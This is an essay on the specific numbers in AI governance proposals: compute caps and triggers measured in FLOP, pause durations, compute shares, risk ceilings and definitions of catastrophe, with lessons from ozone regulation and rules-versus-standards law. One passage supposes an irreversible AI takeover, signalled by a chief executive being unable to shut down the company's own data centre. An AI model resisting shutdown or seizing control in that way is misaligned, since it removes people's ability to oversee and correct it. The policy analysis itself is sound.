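# Specific Numbers in AI Policy Proposals: Whether to State Them and How to Justify Them

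## The numbers that AI proposals contain

Proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often contain a specific number, such as the largest amount of computation a company may use to train a model, the number of months for which development should stop, or the highest probability of catastrophe a developer may create. People who agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic can still choose very different numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit anyone from training a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and regard even a 10 percent chance of human extinction as unacceptable. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) also proposes limiting computation to prevent superintelligence,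 meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but its limit is 10^27 operations, a thousand times higher.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that only four name a limit on computation. The prohibition starts at 10^24 operations in MIRI's proposal, at 10^25 in one by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, and at 10^27 both in Aguirre's and in *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. These writers agree about the danger, so the danger alone cannot explain why their limits range from 10^24 to 10^27. Anyone who drafts or judges such a proposal therefore has to decide whether it should include a number, and what further reasons would justify that number.

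### What the operations amount to

These limits count floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations a developer uses to train a model. FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. Dividing a total by a speed gives a time, so one can convert a figure such as 10^25 FLOP into a number of chips running for a number of days.

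Take the H100, an AI chip from Nvidia, and suppose that one of them sustains about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s during training. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, the arithmetic is:

- 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 seconds of work for a single chip
- 2.5 × 10^10 ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 290,000 chip-days
- 290,000 chip-days ÷ 10,000 chips ≈ 29 days

The sustained rate is an assumption. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, and they work faster when they handle numbers at lower precision. Scher and colleagues, in estimating the cost of training runs, assumed that a newer Nvidia chip would reach half of its peak speed in an 8-bit number format. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, the run above would take about 12 days instead of 29. That difference would matter a lot to an engineer planning a schedule, but it is small compared with the factor of 1,000 between the two bans.

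On the original assumption, 10,000 H100s would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three days. They would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and reaching it in a month would require about a million H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so a million would draw roughly 1,000 megawatts.

Several well-known models fall between the two limits. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, according to the estimates that Scher and colleagues use. Their proposed agreement would let people keep using existing models but forbid training new ones on that scale. Aguirre's limit is at least 200 times the training compute of either model.

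A total also depends on what one counts. Aguirre's Keep the Future Human sketches a tally that includes every computation that could have changed a model's output, so data preparation counts as well as training. If another AI model produced some of the data, that model's computations count too, unless a person has since changed the data significantly. Some proposals set more than one limit. MIRI's proposal has a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, the further training that follows a model's main run. Aguirre and Miotti limit computing speed as well as totals. Aguirre's ceiling of 10^20 FLOP/s equals the output of about 250,000 H100s at the rate assumed above, and Miotti's is a tenth of that.

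### Six kinds of figure

A numerical target is any figure in a proposed rule. Some numbers in policy debates are not targets. For example, in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that a slowdown could greatly reduce the risk if it "bought us even an extra year or two", as The Indian Express reported. He was describing a benefit, not a rule that a company could break by moving faster. Numerical targets fall into six kinds, which differ in what they measure and in what happens when someone crosses one.

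A trigger threshold is a figure above which duties such as reporting or testing begin, while the activity stays legal. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) explains that providers of models above that line have to meet requirements for general-purpose AI with systemic risk. A trigger can also combine compute with other quantities. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed duties for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report a serious security incident within 15 days.

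A compute cap is a figure above which training or running a model is illegal. MIRI's 10^24 FLOP and Aguirre's 10^27 FLOP are both caps. A proposal can contain both a cap and a trigger. Scher and colleagues, for example, would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and leave smaller runs unregulated.

The same figure can also trigger extra requirements in one text and set a cap in another. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the two chambers of Congress on 23 and 24 September 2026. The House version covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported, and a new secretary would adjust that figure every year. In Europe, developers of systems above 10^25 must meet extra requirements, whereas the House bill would bar them from training, modifying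 or fine-tuning those systems during a pause.

A duration is a length of time for which work must stop or wait. The best-known example is a pause, a temporary stop to the development of more capable models while people keep using existing ones. An open letter of March 2023 asked for a pause of at least six months. Recent proposals range from weeks to a decade. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei suggested that a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei wants any federal law to have five elements, including a speed limit on this process, in which AI systems help build their successors. In October 2026, more than two dozen academics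 proposed stopping the training of frontier models for perhaps ten years. Two of them explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that manufacturers would switch from chips that can train such models to chips that can only run existing ones.

Instead of a date, some drafters use an exit condition, a stated event or finding that ends a pause or ban. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would last until a new federal department was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. An earlier Sanders bill, from March 2026, would halt the construction of new data centres until legislation to protect the public from the dangers of AI is in place. The U.S. Senate (2026) referred that bill to its commerce committee.

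A share of compute is the minimum or maximum portion of its computing capacity that a company may devote to a given use. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) tentatively proposes that companies use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish, which would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) instead caps capabilities research at 15 percent, as part of a plan to move compute away from it. Proposals differ on which uses should get less compute when another gets more. The economist Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capabilities research.

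A risk ceiling limits the probability of catastrophe that a developer may incur in a given period. The AI Futures Project gives the example "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month". Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk from each company, and the regulator would take a weighted average of their estimates. The group prefers this in principle to limits on compute, which it regards as imperfect proxies for danger. It concedes that a risk ceiling is easier for an incompetent or malicious government to abuse, because an assessor's judgement is harder to check than a count of operations.

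A definition of harm sets how bad an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe. A 1 percent ceiling on probability has no clear meaning until someone defines the outcome it applies to. The AI Futures Project mentions more than one billion deaths as one possible sign of an irreversible takeover by AI. It leans towards earlier signs, such as a chief executive being unable to turn off the company's own data centre, because governments may lose the power to intervene long before a billion people have died. These earlier signs contain no number, and legislators can also describe the harm in words. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, refers to the "disempowerment of humanity" and gives the overthrow of the US government as an example.

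The table sets out one current example of each kind.

| Kind of figure | Example | Author and date | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger threshold | Extra requirements above 10^25 FLOP | European Union, AI Act, 2024 (Kumar and Manning) | Enacted |
| Compute cap | No training of systems at or above 10^25 operations during a pause | Casar, House bill H.R. 10538, September 2026 (The Standard) | Introduced, in committee |
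| Duration | 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to build a successor | Amodei, November 2026 (Common Dreams) | Proposed |
| Share of compute | At least 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research | AI Futures Project, 2026 | Proposed |
| Risk ceiling | Less than 1 percent existential risk per company per month | AI Futures Project, 2026 | Proposed |
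| Definition of harm | More than one billion deaths | AI Futures Project, 2026 | Proposed, as one option among several |

Only the European figure has the force of law. President Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override his veto. After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. A cap like Casar's would therefore need many Republican votes.

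### Risk, limit and figure

People arguing about these figures often conflate three questions: whether the risk is real, whether some limit on AI development is warranted, and whether the proposed limit is the right one. A person can answer yes to one and still answer no to the next, or have no opinion on it.

Surveys, experiments and incidents provide evidence about whether the risk is real. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Someone who doubts that result has a reason to reject every cap on the list, whatever its size.

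Others take the risk seriously but hesitate over any limit. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the think tank Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues find the possible dangers of automated AI research serious enough to justify preparing now. They are not certain that a slowdown would do more good than harm, in part because a government might regulate badly. A better-chosen number of FLOP would not remove that doubt. A proposal can also call for a limit without stating its size. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a system in which governments and developers would decide together when to slow down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*.

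MIRI and Aguirre both accept the risk and want a hard cap on training compute, so they disagree only about where to set it. Amodei and Casar also agree that the law should restrain AI developers, but they differ over how much. Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", while Casar responded to the November essay by demanding a ban on AI that is too powerful for humans to control, Common Dreams reported. More evidence of danger might change how strict either man thinks the law should be, but it would not by itself settle whether a waiting period should last 60 or 90 days.

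Choosing a figure became urgent in 2026, when people with the power to impose limits began to propose them. On 3 September Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Nine days later, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. Legislators now face what ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes as countless proposals for slowing AI, with no agreement on what a slowdown would look like.

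## What a risk assessment leaves undecided

A risk assessment is an estimate of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, not a decision about what to do. An estimate such as a 10 percent chance that advanced AI causes human extinction contains no information about compute, the cost of a cap, or how much danger the public would accept.

### From a probability to a limit

The argument that a numerical target needs a justification of its own has eight steps:

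1. A probability of catastrophe describes what may happen if people act in a certain way. It does not settle what they should do.
2. To get from the probability to a limit, one has to assume how much risk is acceptable.
3. One has to assume how the regulated quantity affects the risk. Compute is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a rule uses in place of the danger it is really about, and a proxy can track the danger closely or loosely.
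4. One has to assume what the limit would cost, including the benefits that people would lose or wait longer for.
5. One has to assume what rivals will do, since a limit on one company or country does not bind the others.
6. Because any of these assumptions may be mistaken, one has to decide which error is worse, a limit that is too strict or one that is too loose.
7. People can agree on the probability and reasonably disagree about any of the assumptions in steps 2 to 6, and changing one of them can change the limit.
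8. Evidence for the probability, however strong, therefore cannot justify a particular figure by itself.

Someone who has shown that the danger is real still has to justify a figure such as 10^24 before asking others to accept it. This does not imply that any proposed figure is wrong, or that a figure has to be exact to be useful. Research could help by showing how compute relates to danger or how a rival government responds to a treaty. But how much risk is acceptable, and which error is worse, are partly questions of value, and better measurements would not end disagreement about them.

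### One estimate, several limits

An invented example shows how much the added assumptions matter. A country expects its largest training runs to reach 10^28 FLOP within ten years. All its experts agree that reaching that level would bring a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The government wants to cap training compute at some power of ten.

Suppose that each tenfold reduction in the cap halves the risk. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would bring it to 5 percent, 10^26 to 2.5 percent, 10^25 to 1.25 percent and 10^24 to about 0.6 percent. A minister who considers 3 percent acceptable would choose 10^26, the highest of these caps that keeps the risk below that level. Another minister who accepts only 1 percent would choose 10^24. The two ministers agree on the risk at each cap and disagree only about how much risk to accept, but their caps differ by a factor of 100.

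The table adds two variations, with the 10 percent estimate unchanged throughout.

| Acceptable risk | Effect of each tenfold reduction | Share of the risk from rivals outside the cap | Highest cap that meets the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | Halves the risk | None | 10^26 FLOP |
| 1 percent | Halves the risk | None | 10^24 FLOP |
| 3 percent | Lowers the risk by a fifth | None | 10^22 FLOP |
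| 3 percent | Halves the domestic risk | Half | No cap is low enough |

In the third row, compute is a weaker proxy, perhaps because developers find ways to get the same capability with less of it. After five reductions the risk is still 10 × 0.8^5 ≈ 3.3 percent, and only the sixth brings it down to 2.6 percent. In the last row, rivals abroad account for 5 of the 10 percentage points, so even a total domestic ban would leave the risk at 5 percent. A government in that position needs an agreement with its rivals, and lowering the number in its own law would not replace one.

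Now suppose the experts cannot tell whether a tenfold reduction in the cap halves the risk or lowers it by only a fifth. A minister who fears a cap that is too loose would choose 10^22 FLOP, and one who fears needless harm to science and industry would choose 10^26. Both ministers accept the same level of risk and use the same probability and evidence, so their caps differ by a factor of 10,000 only because they disagree about which error is worse.

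The government can also decide without setting an acceptable level of risk, by weighing the cost of each reduction against the risk it removes. Under the earlier assumption that each tenfold reduction halves the risk, the first three lower it by 5, 2.5 and 1.25 percentage points, and the fourth by only about 0.6. If the public would tolerate one extra point of risk to avoid the cost of each reduction, the first three are worth making and the government should stop at 10^25. If the public would tolerate two extra points, the government should stop at 10^26.

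Real drafters do not know any of these inputs precisely. If the first minister would accept anything from 2 to 4 percent, the same arithmetic gives caps from about 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The assumptions support that range and rule out figures far outside it, but they do not justify choosing one figure within it over another. Much of the disagreement about whether numbers in AI proposals are arbitrary comes from confusing the choice of a range with the choice of a figure within it. There can be good reasons for the range even if the exact figure is arbitrary.

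### The same gap in pollution law

Regulators of air pollution and toxic chemicals faced this problem long before anyone proposed a compute cap. In 1983 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published an influential report that distinguished risk assessment from risk management. As *Shifting Sands* (Coglianese and Marchant, 2004) explains, risk assessment characterises the harm that a hazard may do to people's health, while risk management is the choice of a response, including the level of a standard. To make that choice, officials also consider politics, economics and engineering, and must judge how much risk is acceptable and what costs are reasonable.

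The boundary is not perfectly clean, because assessors also make policy judgements, such as which health effects to count or how to extrapolate from a small group to a whole population. An assessor of AI risk must likewise decide what counts as a catastrophe and how many years to consider. A later report from the same council warned against separating the two activities too strictly in practice. But as Coglianese and Marchant point out, this criticism shows that values enter the assessment as well, not that science could settle the final choice.

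This distinction was disputed in 1997, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightened its ozone standard from 0.09 to 0.08 parts per million. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set air standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety, but the agency had found no concentration at which it could be confident that ozone was harmless. Carol Browner, who led the EPA, told reporters that the standard was a question of science, not judgement. The agency's own scientific advisers disagreed. They found no bright line between the proposed standards and called the choice of a specific level a policy judgement.

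Truckers, small businesses and several states sued. In *American Trucking Associations, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1999), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard the case, asked why the agency had chosen 0.08 and not a neighbouring value. The EPA had explained that more people suffer more serious effects at 0.09 than at 0.08. The court replied that the same was true of 0.08 compared with 0.07. It likened the agency to an official whom Congress had ordered to select "big guys" and who said he would judge them by height and weight, but didn't say how tall or heavy they had to be.

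The EPA had offered three reasons for not going below 0.08: the effects there were milder and less certain, its advisers agreed that the standard should not be lower, and 0.07 was closer to the peaks that ozone sometimes reaches naturally. The majority found none of these sufficient. Effects become less certain at every step down, so the first reason could also justify refusing to clean up air as deadly as London's fog of 1952. The advisers had not explained their view. The third reason would also favor 0.09 over 0.08, since 0.08 is closer to the natural peaks. The agency's reasons for tightening the standard didn't identify a stopping point either, since the mere possibility of harm could justify a standard of zero.

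In his dissent, Judge David Tatel gave a reason for setting the standard at 0.08 rather than 0.07. A single measurement of natural ozone had fallen between the two, so a region that exceeded 0.08 would do so because of human activity that it could control. The majority conceded that this might be a sound interpretation of the law but objected that the EPA had not explicitly adopted it. The principle that a standard should not prohibit natural ozone levels favors 0.08 over 0.07, while the fact that ozone is harmful does not distinguish between them. The drafter of a compute cap could use a comparable principle, such as permitting every model size that people can already download.

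In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations, Inc.* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the ruling. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Court had never required a statute to contain a "determinate criterion" for how much harm is too much. He read "requisite" to mean sufficient but not more than necessary, and concluded that the word gave enough guidance. The Court also held that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets these standards.

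The reversal and the EPA's eventual victory left in place the agency's duty to give reasons for the numbers it chooses. The justices were deciding whether Congress had unconstitutionally handed its lawmaking power to an agency. They left other challenges to the lower court, which in 2002 upheld the standards under the ordinary test of whether the agency had acted arbitrarily. Coglianese and Marchant doubt that the 2002 decision was right. They also quote a 1983 ruling in which the D.C. Circuit rejected the EPA's reasoning about lead in petrol. The judges wrote that, by that reasoning, harm to health would allow the agency "to justify any lead standard at all" without explaining the level it chose.

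Marchant had represented the trucking associations early in the case, and Coglianese was counsel for a group of scholars who filed a brief in the Supreme Court, but their diagnosis does not depend on siding with the truckers. They describe four principles that could produce a consistent standard: eliminate all risk, avoid unacceptable risk, avoid unacceptable cost, or balance costs against benefits. For a pollutant with no safe level, eliminating all risk means a limit of zero or the natural background level, which nobody wanted. The ban on considering costs ruled out two of the remaining three. In their view, the agency had to set a limit without openly using the considerations that could determine it, so it presented its choice as science. Advocates of an AI limit who refuse to discuss what it would cost put themselves in a similar position.

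Wagner (1995), in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, had already used the term "science charade" for this habit, in which an agency exaggerates the part that science played in setting a standard to avoid answering for the underlying policy choice. In her account, officials first choose a goal, such as that a chemical should harm no more than one person in a million, and then calculate the concentration that meets it. The goal is openly a policy choice. The calculation looks scientific, but it often depends on quantities that no experiment can yet measure. For example, researchers can count the nasal tumours that high doses of formaldehyde cause in mice, but they cannot measure what low doses do to people. The physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term "trans-science" for such problems, which can be stated as scientific questions but cannot be answered by science.

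Converting a risk ceiling into a number of FLOP involves the same two steps, and the second is even harder. Toxicologists could experiment on mice, but no experiment can show how often a training run of 10^26 FLOP ends in catastrophe. A drafter who presents 10^26 as the result of a technical calculation would therefore be hiding assumptions that readers ought to be able to dispute.

A drafter can also make the opposite mistake of calling the whole cap a political decision, which shields its factual claims from testing. In *The Reverse Science Charade*, Conrad (2003) accepted that Wagner had amply documented her case but argued that science still informs choices in which policy plays a large part. Conrad was counsel for the American Chemistry Council, whose members had an interest in making regulators prove their claims, but the point is still a good one. Acceptable risk is a value judgement,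 but a drafter should leave the claim that models below 10^24 FLOP cannot do some dangerous task open to testing.

### A line has to go somewhere

Some people think that requiring a justification is too demanding. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes gave the classic statement of this view in his dissent in *Louisville Gas & Electric Co. v. Coleman* (1928). Kentucky taxed the recording of mortgages that ran for five years or more and exempted shorter ones. The Supreme Court's majority found the distinction arbitrary and struck the tax down. Holmes replied that the law often has to separate extremes that shade into each other, such as night and day or childhood and maturity. Any exact point between them looks arbitrary by itself, because it could as well lie a little to one side. But because there has to be a line, and neither mathematics nor logic can fix it, he argued that we should accept the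 legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark".

Critics of compute limits often ask why a law says 10^25 FLOP and not 9 × 10^24, and this is a good answer to them. If their objection succeeded, it would also defeat every speed limit and voting age. If there are sound reasons to restrict very large training runs and leave small ones alone, the law needs a boundary, and a developer just above it has no special grievance.

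Holmes's argument works less well for the choice between 10^24 and 10^27. He was speaking of a line that might move "a little". Moving the age of majority from 18 to 21 raises it by about 17 percent, but the proposed caps differ by a factor of 1,000. His examples also have familiar extremes, such as noon and midnight, but nobody has seen a superintelligent system, so nobody can say how much compute one takes. People will therefore disagree about how wide the uncertain range between the extremes is, and so about which caps are reasonable.

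Holmes was also telling judges when to defer to a legislature that had already voted. An advocate who wants legislators to adopt a figure cannot claim the same deference, because the legislators must decide whether it is reasonable.

Adrian Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, developed a similar defence of regulators in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law* (2015). An agency sometimes has to act when it cannot even assign probabilities to the outcomes, or when more research would cost more than its findings are likely to be worth. It then has a good reason to choose something but no reason to prefer one option to another. Picking one is rational even though the pick is arbitrary, and the agency cannot give a judge a reason for that particular pick because there isn't one.

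Wagner's history of toxic chemicals supports Vermeule on this point. By 1987 American agencies had issued fewer than 15 percent of the standards they needed under laws that based limits on science, partly because experts kept debating incomplete evidence. When Congress switched to rules based on what technology could achieve, agencies finished about three times as many standards in the same amount of time. *If Not Science, Then What*, from the advocacy group Center for Progressive Reform, favours such rules for a related reason, which is that a legal test like "unreasonable risk" encourages officials to claim that science left them no choice. Requiring a derivation for every number can thus leave a danger unregulated or encourage officials to invent a derivation.

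In the invented example, Vermeule's argument would justify the first minister's choice of 10^26 FLOP from a range of 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26, because the number is round and easy to remember and the assumptions give no reason to prefer another. A minister might also copy a figure that other countries already use, so that developers need only one set of records. These are honest reasons for choosing a specific number, though they are unrelated to danger.

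The choice between 10^22 and 10^26 is different. The ministers who favour those caps disagree about which error is worse and are unsure how strongly compute affects risk. They can still debate the first question and gather evidence on the second, so the argument for an arbitrary pick does not yet apply. The D.C. Circuit took a similar position on ozone. It accepted that the EPA could use its judgement to choose a point within a range of uncertain effects, but did not accept the phrase "policy judgment" as a complete justification.

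### Whether extreme risk justifies any effective limit

Others accept that ordinary regulation requires this kind of weighing but regard extinction as an exception. With about eight billion people alive, lowering the probability of extinction by one percentage point prevents 80 million deaths in expectation, not counting future generations. They argue that no plausible loss of profit or convenience compares with that, so if a limit would work, there is little point in arguing about whether it is slightly too strict.

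The argument does remove some objections to a cap. If the risk is as high as its proponents believe, the high cost to AI companies is not a serious reason to reject one. The argument also supports choosing a cap that may be too strict over one that may be too loose.

But the claim that extinction is terrible gives no reason to stop tightening the cap. In the invented example, lowering the cap from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP reduces the risk by about 0.6 percentage points, or 50 million expected deaths. Lowering it from 10^20 to 10^19 still reduces the risk by about 0.02 points, or 1.6 million expected deaths. The same reasoning supports both steps. Yet at the speed assumed earlier, a single H100 performs 10^19 operations in about seven hours, so a cap at that level would prohibit training a model on one chip for a working day. Few people who want to prevent superintelligence want that. They evidently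 believe that the risk becomes negligible at some higher level, or that a very strict rule would be too burdensome or would collapse. Either belief would be a reason for a particular figure, but neither follows from the claim that extinction is terrible.

Calling a limit "effective" also assumes that the regulated quantity influences the risk and that the people who matter comply. It is difficult to establish both, and showing that extinction would be a calamity establishes neither.

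A stricter limit can also make matters worse. During the ozone dispute, some commentators argued that ozone near the ground also screens out ultraviolet light, so removing all of it might cause skin cancers. Coglianese and Marchant explain that in such a case even a regulator who cares only about health should not aim for zero. Harm is lowest at the limit where a further reduction would cause as much harm as it prevents. The EPA later judged the ultraviolet effect too uncertain to justify a looser standard, but the same reasoning applies wherever a limit has dangerous side effects. If a very low cap drove training into secret facilities or gave a more reckless rival the advantage, someone who cared only about survival would prefer a higher cap. Determining whether a low cap would have those effects requires evidence, however high the stakes are.

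### Doubts about the probability itself

The discussion so far has taken the risk estimate for granted. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They consider three ways to estimate a probability. The first is to count past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but no past events are similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from theory, as astronomers use physics to find the chance of an asteroid impact, but no comparable theory predicts what advanced AI will do. The third is to rely on forecasters' personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a feeling expressed as a number.

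Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record does not solve the problem, because it comes from events of a different kind. The usual scoring methods also barely penalise a forecaster who exaggerates a rare danger. Under the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, someone who gives 1 percent to an event that does not happen loses 0.0001 points, and someone who gives 0.01 percent loses almost nothing. The first forecast is a hundred times the second, but it would take a very large number of questions to find out which forecaster was better. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that legitimacy requires a government to give people reasons for restricting their freedom, and that a probability reasonable people can reject is a poor reason.

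The spread of the estimates supports their doubts. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record on other questions, gave 0.38 percent. The two groups discussed the question for months without coming much closer.

One reply is that nobody can avoid the judgement by refusing to state it. A government that sets no limit is acting as if the danger were too small to justify one. *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander from earlier in 2024, argues that people who reject numerical probabilities still use words like "unlikely", which express the same belief less clearly. He is right that numbers make beliefs easier to compare, but they do not make the beliefs reliable, and reliability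 was Narayanan and Kapoor's main concern.

A more useful reply is that a policy may not need a precise probability. A limit is worth having if the probability of catastrophe, times the fraction of that risk which the limit removes, times the loss from a catastrophe, is greater than the cost of the limit. Rearranging this gives a break-even probability:

break-even probability = cost of the limit ÷ (fraction of the risk removed × loss from a catastrophe)

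Suppose a cap costs $10 trillion and eight billion lives are valued at $10 million each, for a total loss of $80,000 trillion. If the cap removes half of the risk, the break-even probability is 10 ÷ (0.5 × 80,000) = 0.025 percent. Both medians from the tournament are well above that, so the experts and the superforecasters should both support the cap, even though their estimates differ eightfold. If the cap removes only 1 percent of the risk, the break-even probability rises to 1.25 percent, which falls between the two medians, so the experts should support the cap and the superforecasters should oppose it.

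So unreliable probabilities are a small problem for cheap measures, such as a duty to report large training runs, and a serious one for some other proposals, most of all a rule that itself contains a probability, such as a ceiling of 1 percent a month. This fits much of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, since they favour policies that would help under a wide range of estimates, including very low ones. The calculation also shows that the fraction of the risk a limit removes can matter as much as the probability of catastrophe. Advocates and critics have argued at length about the probability but far less about the fraction.

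### What a justification must supply

A person who proposes a figure does not have to prove that it is better than every neighbouring value, but should be able to supply seven things:

- Purpose: the harm that the figure should prevent, or the work for which it should gain time.
- Quantity: why the rule measures compute, months or probability, and how closely that measure follows the danger.
- Value: the steps that lead from the purpose to this number, including the assumptions about acceptable risk, costs and rivals.
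- Range: the lowest and highest numbers that the same assumptions would support, with an admission if the choice between them is a convention.
- Direction of error: whether a limit that is too strict or one that is too loose would be worse, and which way the figure leans as a result.
- Revision: who may change the number, how often and on what evidence.
- Exit: the date, event or finding that would end the limit.

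## Deciding whether to state a number at all

A drafter can support a limit on AI without stating a number. A law could forbid training runs above 10^25 FLOP, or it could require developers to keep risk at an acceptable level and let officials decide what counts as acceptable. Lawyers call the first kind of law a rule, like a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, and the second a standard, like a duty to drive at a reasonable speed.

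### When precision is worth its cost

Whether a law is a rule or a standard, somebody has to work out what it requires in a particular case. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses when that work happens and how much of it there is. Lawmakers who write a rule do the work once, in advance. Under a standard, each person has to do it before acting, and a judge or official does it again afterwards. A rule therefore usually takes more work to write than a standard, but less to interpret and apply. Precision is most worthwhile when a law will govern the same kind of conduct many times.

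Suppose a government would spend $20 million on the research and consultation behind a compute limit, but only $2 million on a law requiring models to be "acceptably safe". Checking a planned training run against the limit costs the developer and the regulator $0.1 million between them. Settling whether the run is acceptably safe costs them $2 million. The limit therefore costs $18 million more to write and saves $1.9 million per run:

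break-even number of runs = 18 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 9.5

Stating a number costs less than using a standard if there are at least ten training runs. But few companies train frontier models. If they plan five large runs a year between them and the number goes out of date every year, the government spends an extra $18 million a year to save $9.5 million, so the standard is the better choice. If permanent staff can revise the number for $3 million a year, the total savings exceed the total extra cost in the third year.

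Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to act on a law when they can easily find out what it permits, whereas under a standard they have to guess what a court will later decide. He treated a law's level of detail as a separate question from whether it is a rule or a standard. Critics sometimes call a compute limit crude because it applies equally to a weather model and a model that can design viruses. A more detailed rule, with a lower limit for models trained on biological data, would partly meet that objection without becoming a standard.

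The comparison changes when the harm could be irreversible. After a car crash, a court can decide what speed would have been reasonable, but no court could review a case after human extinction. Officials would therefore have to apply a safety standard before each large training run, perhaps through a licence. They would have to examine all of these runs, including the many harmless ones, so the standard would lose one of its usual advantages, which is that courts examine only the cases that reach them.

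Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, applied the legal literature to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. They recommend that lawmakers begin mostly with broad principles, such as a duty to keep risk at an acceptable level. Regulators and independent assessors would closely monitor compliance, and the requirements would become more specific as good practice emerged. In their view, a requirement should be very specific only if people understand the risk well and know what behaviour would reduce it. They judged that many safety practices did not meet that test at the time. For example, companies relied on evaluations of dangerous capabilities, although there were no best practices for such evaluations.

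That argument is stronger against prescribing a safety test than against prohibiting a training run. A law could require a test that turns out to prove nothing, but a developer who never trains a model does avoid the danger from that model. It is still uncertain how low the cap has to be. Schuett and colleagues mention compute limits as an option for policymakers who reject their assumptions, one of which is that developers are best placed to invent safety measures. Someone who believes that no developer can yet make superintelligence safe has little reason to leave that work to developers.

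American nuclear regulation took the opposite path to the one Schuett and colleagues recommend. It began with detailed rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after the rules had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and had begun to seem too burdensome. But Schuett and colleagues note that the early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry did, because the US military had developed the technology first. AI regulators know less than the companies, which makes it harder for them to write good rules at the start.

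### Arguments for and against a figure

A numerical limit makes a breach easier to prove. An inspector with a developer's chip records can check whether the total computation exceeded 10^24 FLOP, whereas a regulator who wants to show that a model was not "safe and secure" has to win a technical argument. This matters most in an agreement between rival governments, which are unlikely to accept each other's word that a training programme is reasonable.

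But people can satisfy a number while defeating its purpose. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI developer could similarly shift computation to where it isn't counted, which is one reason Aguirre would count the computation used to produce a model's training data. Still, having a numerical limit let regulators prove Volkswagen's breach, because on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that American law allowed. If the law had required only "reasonably clean" cars, the company would have had less need to cheat and a better defence.

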